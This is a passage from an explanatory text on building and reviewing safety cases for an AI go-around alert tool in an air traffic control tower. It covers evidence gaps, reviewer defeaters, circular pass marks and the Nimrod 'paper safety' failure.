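Keane and colleagues present two of the smaller claims in detail. One is that the language model GPT-5 creates the practice scenarios that users ask for. They require a perfect score on their tests, which GPT-5 reached after software pointed out its errors and let it try again. The other concerns simulated Boeing 737-800 descents, whose durations differed from the real ones by about 32 seconds on average when the two distributions were compared as a whole. They set no pass mark for this comparison, so a reviewer can't tell whether the error is small enough. Instead, they are guided by whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions improve.

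The case is unfinished, and Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is assured. The twin cannot simulate holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at or above a certain speed as an exact speed. Keane and colleagues also leave open whether the twin can be assured separately from the agents that learn in it. The claim does not cover safety, because the twin is for training and development.

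The case is still relevant to the tower because much of the evidence for Goal 5 comes from a simulator. The provider should be able to show that simulated go-arounds start at realistic points and alerts appear after realistic delays. Otherwise, 149 trials without an error are evidence only about the simulator.

Paterson and colleagues cite a complete AMLAS argument for a machine-learning wildfire alert. It addresses two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one, which correspond to the go-around tool's missed and false alerts. A provider could reuse the argument's structure but would need its own evidence.

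AI tools have only very recently entered live use in air traffic control. In July 2026, Stroeve and colleagues wrote that AI-based systems were not in operational use in air traffic operations rooms or cockpits, although AI helped with less critical tasks such as weather prediction. The FAA launched SMART two months later, and lawmakers have since asked for its safety evidence.

### How a reviewer attacks the argument

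The people who write a case spend months collecting evidence that supports it. The reviewer should be somebody else and should look for reasons why the case might be wrong. A defeater is a fact that would break a claim, or would break the link between a claim and its evidence. Paul and colleagues cite earlier research that used defeaters to examine doubts about three machine-learning systems. For the go-around tool, a reviewer might suggest these:

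| Goal | Possible defeater | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Not available" appears almost three times a day, and controllers stop noticing it | Ask controllers at random moments whether the tool is working |
| 3 | After a hold, controllers squeeze the delayed departure into a smaller gap | Compare the gaps after holds with ordinary ones |
| 4 | The trial year had unusually light winds | Compare it with ten years of weather records |
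| 5 | The simulator trials used volunteers who liked the tool | Choose controllers from the duty roster |
| 6 | An update to the arrival sequencing program changes which aircraft the tool treats as next | Add the program's version to the baseline, and run the old and new versions side by side |

The defeater for Goal 3 would change the safety assessment, which treats a false alert as a harmless delay. The one for Goal 6 shows a gap in the invented airport's change control. The hourly check covers only the tool's own files, and the nightly replay uses recorded data, so both would give normal results after the update. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that AI models from outside suppliers pose a similar problem because they may change without the system owner's control.

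Evidence is **circular** if it depends on the claim it is supposed to support. Goal 4 requires the model to predict at least 15 per cent of go-arounds. The provider chose that figure because earlier tests suggested about 20 per cent, so passing shows only that the model still performs roughly as it did before. The provider did not derive the figure from the safety objective, which concerns late responses by controllers.

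At a recall of 20 per cent, the tower breaks even on that objective if controllers respond late in 1.25 per cent of the cases the model misses. At the pass mark of 15 per cent, the break-even point falls to 1.18 per cent, so a model that barely passes leaves less room for controllers to become complacent. The provider should present the pass mark as a check that the model works as tested, not as proof that it meets the objective.

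These figures rest on the assumption that controllers without the tool respond late in 1 per cent of cases. The shadow trial can be used to measure that rate, because controllers work without alerts for the whole year. But if they respond late once in 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.4 per cent. The provider has not yet defined "late" in seconds and must do so before the trial begins. If it chose the definition after seeing the first results in service, it could make almost any year look acceptable.

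Some claims are wider in scope than the evidence for them. Keane and colleagues trained their trajectory model on data from July to September 2019, but their top claim is not limited to summer. Paul and colleagues' sample requirements cover the approach as well as the landing, although the training images show an aircraft already on the runway. At the invented airport, the tool may operate in headwinds of up to 35 knots. Suppose only 200 arrivals in the trial year met headwinds above 30 knots. At the usual rate, we would expect fewer than one go-around among them, so the trial can't measure recall in those winds. The provider can look for more examples in older recordings or lower the limit to 30 knots.

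**Assumptions that nobody monitors.** The reviewer goes through the listed assumptions and asks who would notice if each became false. Goal 2 assumes that traffic has not increased since the tool was introduced, but none of the ten measures in the monitoring plan counts departures. If managers added two departures an hour after a good first year, the fallback procedure might no longer be safe, yet no monitoring limit would be exceeded. The provider should add a monthly comparison of current traffic with levels from before the tool was introduced.

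The reviewer records every finding and the name of the person who has to answer it. That person can supply better evidence, narrow the claim or change the tool. If the provider accepts the remaining doubt, a named manager signs for it, and the authority can see what that manager accepted.

### How a safety case becomes paperwork

None of this helps if the people involved have already decided that the system is safe. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the wider causes of the loss, reports that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft type, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

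The adviser was independent, but Haddon-Cave found that the safety case still contained many errors and missed the main dangers, including the fire risk. As quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to search for hazards, and the work became a "tick-box" exercise. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that the case took four years to produce and that earlier incidents should have served as warnings.

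The best defence of safety cases comes from the Review itself. Haddon-Cave concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft. On this view, the fault lay in how people did the work rather than in the method. The government also kept the method. It accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected a proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

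This defence has a weakness, because its supporters can blame any failure on a badly prepared case. If capable organisations can spend four years on a safety case and miss the main danger, the method at least allows that mistake. Paterson and colleagues offer a more practical defence for machine learning, arguing that where no established safety practice exists, developers have to explain to others why their system is safe enough. A checklist would be easier to complete, but nobody yet knows everything that should be on it. Lee and colleagues also see value in a safety case beyond compliance, because it makes people state their claims and evidence explicitly.

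In the tower, "safe anyway" would mean believing that the tool only gives advice and that controllers have always handled go-arounds. A reviewer can test for this belief by asking what has changed because of the safety case. At the invented airport, these changes include the line-up rule and the limit on short gaps in a tailwind. If the provider could name no such change after a year of work, the reviewer should suspect that its staff had only been filling in forms.
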